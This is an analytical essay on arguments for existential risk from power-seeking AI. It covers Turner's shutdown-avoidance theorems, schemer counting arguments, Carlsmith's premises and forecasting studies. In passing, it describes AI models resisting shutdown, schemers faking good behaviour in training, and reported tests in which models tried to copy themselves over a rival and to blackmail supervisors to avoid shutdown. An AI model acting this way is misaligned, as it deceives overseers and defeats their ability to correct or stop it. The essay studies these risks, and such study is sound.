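Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent could not control. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1 and the agent becomes perfectly patient.

For example, suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down for good. If it goes right, it enters a hallway, chooses one of three rooms and stays there. Let every state's reward be a random number between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has a power of 0.5, the average of one random number. The hallway has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three random numbers, because the robot can pick the best room.

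These values depend on how the rewards are drawn. Turner and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't depend on this, by comparing the different ways to assign a reward function's numbers to the states. If the robot cares only about where it ends up, and the rewards for the four possible endings are 9, 5, 2 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them. In six of these, shutdown gets the 9 and the robot does best by going left, while in the other 18, one of the rooms gets the 9 and the robot does best by going right. The split is the same for any four different numbers.

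The general theorem applies when the options on one side of a fork include a copy of the options on the other. In the example, any one of the rooms is a copy of shutdown if we swap the labels. For any reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions then favor the side with more options as favor the other side. Programmers often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, so for agents that maximize their average reward over the long run, most reward functions favor avoiding it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with *Pac-Man*. A player who dies is stuck on one final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of situations, so most reward functions favor staying alive. This is true even though most of those reward functions are very different from the game's real scoring.

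Turner and colleagues also conjecture that very patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. They have not proved this, and they acknowledge that they don't formally understand when seeking power in their sense takes power away from others.

### A count is not a probability

In the example, 18 of the 24 assignments, or 75%, favor avoiding shutdown. Inferring a 75% chance that a robot will resist being switched off requires assuming that training is equally likely to produce each assignment. Suppose instead that the developers try to make the robot accept shutdown and succeed 90% of the time. The six assignments that favor shutdown then have an average probability of 15%, and the other 18 average about 0.6%. The chance of resistance is 10%, even though 18 of the 24 assignments still favor avoiding shutdown.

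Turner and colleagues themselves note in a footnote that some assignments may be more likely than others in practice, and they later add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. We can't determine how hard from the theorem, because it contains no model of training.

The theorem also assumed that the agent acts optimally, which no real system does in a complicated world. Turner and Tadepalli removed this assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Their version covers many kinds of decision-makers, including some that choose partly at random, as long as changing a parameter can redirect them from one outcome to another. This makes the result much more relevant to real systems, but it is still a count, now of parameter settings.

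The formal definition of power also differs from the everyday one. If the only goal included in the average is to be switched off, the shutdown state has the most power. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's own ends, there is no reason to assume that an AI's power and humanity's power are zero-sum. An AI that wants to calculate digits of π might gain a lot of power in this sense from a faster algorithm, without taking power from anyone else.

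### From useful to catastrophic

Gallow, a philosopher, separates two claims that people often confuse: that power would be useful to an AI, and that it would be rational for the AI to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail.

To test the second claim, he imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are a random draw from all possible desires. In a one-off decision between two acts, Sia is just as likely to prefer either one, whatever the acts are. With three or more acts, or a series of decisions, some biases appear. Sia will tend to favor acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her current desires, and acts that give her more choices later. The robot example shows the last tendency.

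But these biases can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations with three acts, Sia has a 38% chance of choosing the act that leaves least to chance and a 29% chance of choosing the one that leaves most, compared with 33% each with no bias. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. Staying alive could leave more to chance than dying if Sia is a new and disruptive presence in the world. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

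Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also distinguishes pursuing some power from pursuing enough to disempower humanity permanently, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Many agents might do the first without doing the second, and only the second would support a forecast of catastrophe. Thorstad wants more money, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To engage in Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, an AI would have to care so little about the consequences that it accepted humanity's ruin.

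He also objects to the counting. Suppose a designer replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland offers five possible endings and the hallway still offers three, the best ending is in Dreamland in five-eighths of the assignments. By the theorem's reasoning, most reward functions now favor going to Dreamland and leaving the world alone. If we accept this, the danger has an easy solution. If we instead think a clever agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being switched off, then we can infer little from the number of states about what the agent will do, in Dreamland or anywhere else.

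A defender could reply that the rooms differ in ways that matter for many goals, while the varieties of sheep-counting do not. That seems right, but it is an assumption about which goals an AI is likely to have, and the theorem appeared to make such assumptions unnecessary.

Turner has become one of the harshest critics of this kind of reasoning. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* ("x-risk" means existential risk), he says that two of his own papers consist of irrelevant counting arguments. One of his objections concerns the word "reward". In modern training methods, the reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network, and nobody has shown that the finished network will try to get more of it. Counting reward functions is therefore not the same as counting the goals that trained systems might have.

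Turner's main target is a related argument about "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training to gain power later. According to this argument, a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, while a system that behaves well for honest reasons needs a fairly specific one, so training will probably produce a schemer. Turner borrows a counterexample from two other critics, in which a network learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. A function that gets all 992 right can give any answer to the rest, so almost all such functions are useless at addition. Counting functions this way implies that the network will fail on new sums, but it learns to add them correctly.

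Commenters on the post replied that prominent defenders of the argument, such as the researcher Evan Hubinger, had never meant to count functions. Hubinger says he counts settings of the network's internal parameters, or programs weighted by simplicity. This is a better argument in principle, because training does search among parameter settings and some functions correspond to far more settings than others. Turner answers that nobody understands the space of settings well enough to do the count. If Turner is right, the argument is still a reason to investigate, but we can't get a probability from it.

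Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who defend a different argument for catastrophic risk, try to repair the argument from instrumental convergence by assuming more about the AI's circumstances. People might constantly replace AI systems with better models, take the products of their labor and frustrate most of their goals. Systems that value their survival would then have a stronger motive for conflict. A forecaster could estimate the chance that an AI seeks power and self-preservation, the chance that people treat it very badly, and the chance of catastrophe if both are true. Estimates of 50%, 30% and 30%, for example, would give a 4.5% chance of catastrophe by this route. This conclusion is more modest than Bostrom's, but it is a probability, and each estimate behind it is about the world rather than a set of abstract goals.

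Cappelen and colleagues also have better evidence than Thorstad about what models do. Thorstad asked GPT-4o what it would do if its only aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. This shows that it understood the moral problem, but a model can still break a rule it understands. Cappelen and colleagues cite experiments in which one frontier model planned to overwrite a competing model with a copy of itself, and a version of Claude tried to blackmail its supervisors to avoid being shut down. These models pursued power in test scenarios, but neither case comes close to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, so Thorstad's distinction still matters.

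### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, splits his forecast of catastrophe into six premises. He defines power as whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives, and he refers readers to Turner and colleagues for a formal version. His probabilities are his own judgements, which he calls "unstable" and "subjective", and none of them comes from Turner and colleagues' theorem.

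Carlsmith's premises are about what he calls APS systems, which have three properties. An APS system has advanced capabilities, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power, such as science, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It engages in agentic planning, meaning that it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It also has strategic awareness, meaning that its model represents with reasonable accuracy what would happen if it gained or lost power over people. AlphaGo plans, but it has no strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board.

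Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
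| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This scales to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

One can't multiply the probabilities without the conditions. Thorstad discusses the same argument but states the premises without their conditions. That is harmless when he criticizes the premises one at a time, but anyone who estimated his versions separately and multiplied the results would be treating the premises as independent.

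Several of the terms have special meanings. An "incentive" to build APS systems exists even if nobody wants their dangerous properties, just as there are incentives to build flammable tables if people want tables and can only make flammable ones. A trillion 2021 dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. An existential catastrophe drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have, so it need not kill anyone.

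Carlsmith's reasons for doubt also differ from premise to premise. He gives the second a 20% chance of being false, mostly because collections of specialized programs might do the work without planning or strategic awareness. On the third, he expects developers to test for unintended power-seeking and to face penalties for releasing a system that does it. He doubts the fourth partly because smaller accidents should give people a warning. On the fifth, he thinks people could still get the problem under control after a trillion dollars of damage, though he would find the situation dire.

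In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note saying that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. The report still gives the old numbers for the premises, so readers can't tell which of them he changed. Raising premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 56% would be enough to bring the product to 10.1%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also reports that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

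### Loosening a definition

The third premise shows how much a definition can change the product. It covers only power-seeking in situations that a system would encounter after deployment. Carlsmith thinks it would be very difficult to build a system that never seeks power in any situation, but he is much less sure about this narrower standard. A forecaster who overlooks the restriction, and counts a system as misaligned if it would seek power in even one possible situation, might give the premise 80%. If the other numbers stay the same, the product doubles to 10.3%.

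But the other probabilities should change too. The looser definition includes systems that would seek power only in situations they never encounter, and those systems do no damage, so the fourth premise becomes less likely. If the extra systems are all of this kind, its probability falls from 65% to 32.5%, and the product returns to 5.1%. The definition of an intermediate step affects how a forecaster divides the uncertainty among the premises, but it should have little effect on the total, because the catastrophe at the end is the same. A change in the total suggests that the forecaster has adjusted one premise but not the others.

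Loosening the definition of the outcome raises the probability by changing the question. Someone worried about a trillion dollars of damage, and not only about the end of human control, can stop after the fourth premise, where the product is 13.5%.

Carlsmith admits that his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market, and that people who disagree about one of them may be interpreting it differently. He considers the overall probability of permanent disempowerment less ambiguous. Others have restated the argument in their own terms. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) includes a claim about "situational awareness", meaning that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or deployment. A system could know both without understanding what it would gain from power over people, so a probability for situational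 awareness can't replace one for Carlsmith's strategic awareness.

### Too many stages

Multiplying many probabilities can bias the result downward. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Carlsmith describes three ways it can happen. People may fail to imagine how much they would learn if the earlier premises turned out true, so they treat the premises as less correlated than they are. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the product. And the conclusion may be true even if some of the premises are false.

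The second bias alone can be large. If all six premises were certain but a cautious forecaster assigned each one only 90%, the product would be 53%. With twelve premises it would be 28%.

Carlsmith replies that an argument with few premises has the opposite problem, because it can hide how many things have to happen. Some events do require a long series of conditions. He also tried a version with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, for a product of 4.6%, close to his original estimate. This is a weak check because, as he admits, he had grown used to the six premises and was trying to keep his numbers consistent. He agrees about the third bias. He regards his estimate as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises, such as those caused by power-seeking systems that don't meet his definition of APS.

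A better check would be to give the six premises to one randomly chosen group of people and the three premises to another. If their answers differed by as much as the AI Impacts answers about tasks and occupations, the number of premises would affect the forecast more than their beliefs about AI would.

### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the problem from the other end. They start with an argument that has two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive only if one of the premises is false, and there are two main ways for each to be false:

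- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any systems that do want to destroy it.

The probability of doom is the probability that all four of these "survival stories" fail. If the stories have chances of a, b, c and d, each assuming that the earlier ones have failed, then

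P(doom) = (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)(1 − d)

Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, welcomes this because it has people assume that humanity will be destroyed and ask what might prevent that, rather than assume survival and look for threats to it, as they usually do.

Carlsmith's method tends to underestimate the risk because it misses catastrophes that don't fit his premises, while Cappelen and colleagues' method tends to overestimate it because it misses any way to survive that isn't on their list. The philosopher Leonard Dung raised this objection to Cappelen and colleagues' method and proposed a fifth survival story, in which many superhuman AI systems exist and the aligned ones hold the others in check. If the four original stories each have a 50% chance, the probability of doom is 6.25%. Adding a fifth with a 20% chance lowers it to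 5%.

Cappelen and colleagues accept the new story and agree that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons the friend might stay away. The list is never complete, but someone who knows the friend well is unlikely to have missed much. The comparison is generous to their method, because people know from experience why guests miss parties, but nobody has seen a civilization live alongside superhuman AI.

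They also offer a simple model of why Dung's scenario might be safer. Suppose each superintelligent AI has a probability p of being aligned. If a single AI takes control, humanity survives with probability p and otherwise loses everything. If there are many AI systems, a fraction p of them are aligned, and if they bargain peacefully, people end up with roughly that fraction of the world's resources. Most people would prefer a guaranteed half of the resources to a coin toss for all of them. But the model fails if the systems fight instead of bargaining, if even a few misaligned ones can destroy humanity, or if making an AI safe also makes it weaker.

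Another critic, Rory Svarc, argues that a conflict of goals need not lead to destruction, since countries have conflicting goals and mostly don't annihilate each other. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter one another because their power is comparable, while the power of people and superintelligent machines might not be. They add that their forecast covers thousands of years, long enough that even countries might cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

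This period is easy to overlook when comparing their estimates with Carlsmith's, which end in 2070. The outcomes also differ, because Cappelen and colleagues ask whether AI will destroy humanity, while Carlsmith's catastrophe includes futures in which people live on without power. Vredenburgh thinks Cappelen and colleagues should also count a future in which people survive with permanently low welfare. They acknowledge that their definition excludes this, but respond that different definitions of existential risk suit different purposes. They likewise describe the four stories as conceptual engineering, not as the only correct way to divide up the future.

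How the problem is divided into questions matters a great deal when a forecaster has little information. For example, someone with no idea about any of these questions might answer 50% to each.

| Way of dividing the question | Number of estimates | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Cappelen and colleagues' two premises | 2 | 25% |
| Their four survival stories | 4 | 6.3% |
| Carlsmith's six premises | 6 | 1.6% |

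The forecaster has expressed the same ignorance each time. The first two rows describe the same event, so at least one of them must be wrong about what the forecaster believes. Someone who gives each survival story a 50% chance has to give each of the two premises a 25% chance of being true. Working through both versions and correcting the numbers until they agree would be useful and takes only a few minutes.

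### When both sides share a definition

These estimates differ partly because they are based on different definitions of the catastrophe. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about AI. The institute then studied what happens when people who disagree use the same definition, in April and May 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in March 2024, describes the study.

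The institute recruited 22 people, 11 concerned about AI and 11 skeptical. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, and the skeptics were mainly superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and discussed them online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

All of them forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. A million years is too long to wait to score the forecasts, but the definition leaves little doubt about which futures count.

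| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups' estimates came slightly closer, but many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard. At the end, the concerned group's median was still more than 150 times the skeptics'. Possible disagreement about what it means for AI to "cause" a collapse could hardly explain such a large ratio. If we separate verbal from substantive disagreement, almost all of the gap is substantive.

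The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20. Some of the questions also had problems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post asked whether one of them required only that an AI's copies could restart each other if someone switched one off, or that the AI could break into secure private computing clusters and run there. The reader thought the second would be much harder for a frontier model, which needs specialized hardware.

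The last row of the table covers a much wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a major fall in population and very low self-reported well-being. On this question the groups' medians were only ten points apart. The skeptics were far from confident that AI would turn out well, but they doubted that it would wipe out or permanently ruin humanity within the century. Because the question widened the set of outcomes and lengthened the period together, we can't tell from the comparison which change mattered more to them.

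Agreeing on a definition therefore did very little to reduce these people's disagreement, but the choice of definition determined how large it looked. Skeptics put the risk at about one in 800 under one definition and almost one in three under another. Neither figure answers Carlsmith's question, because people living comfortably under the permanent control of machines would not have suffered an unrecoverable collapse and might not report low well-being.
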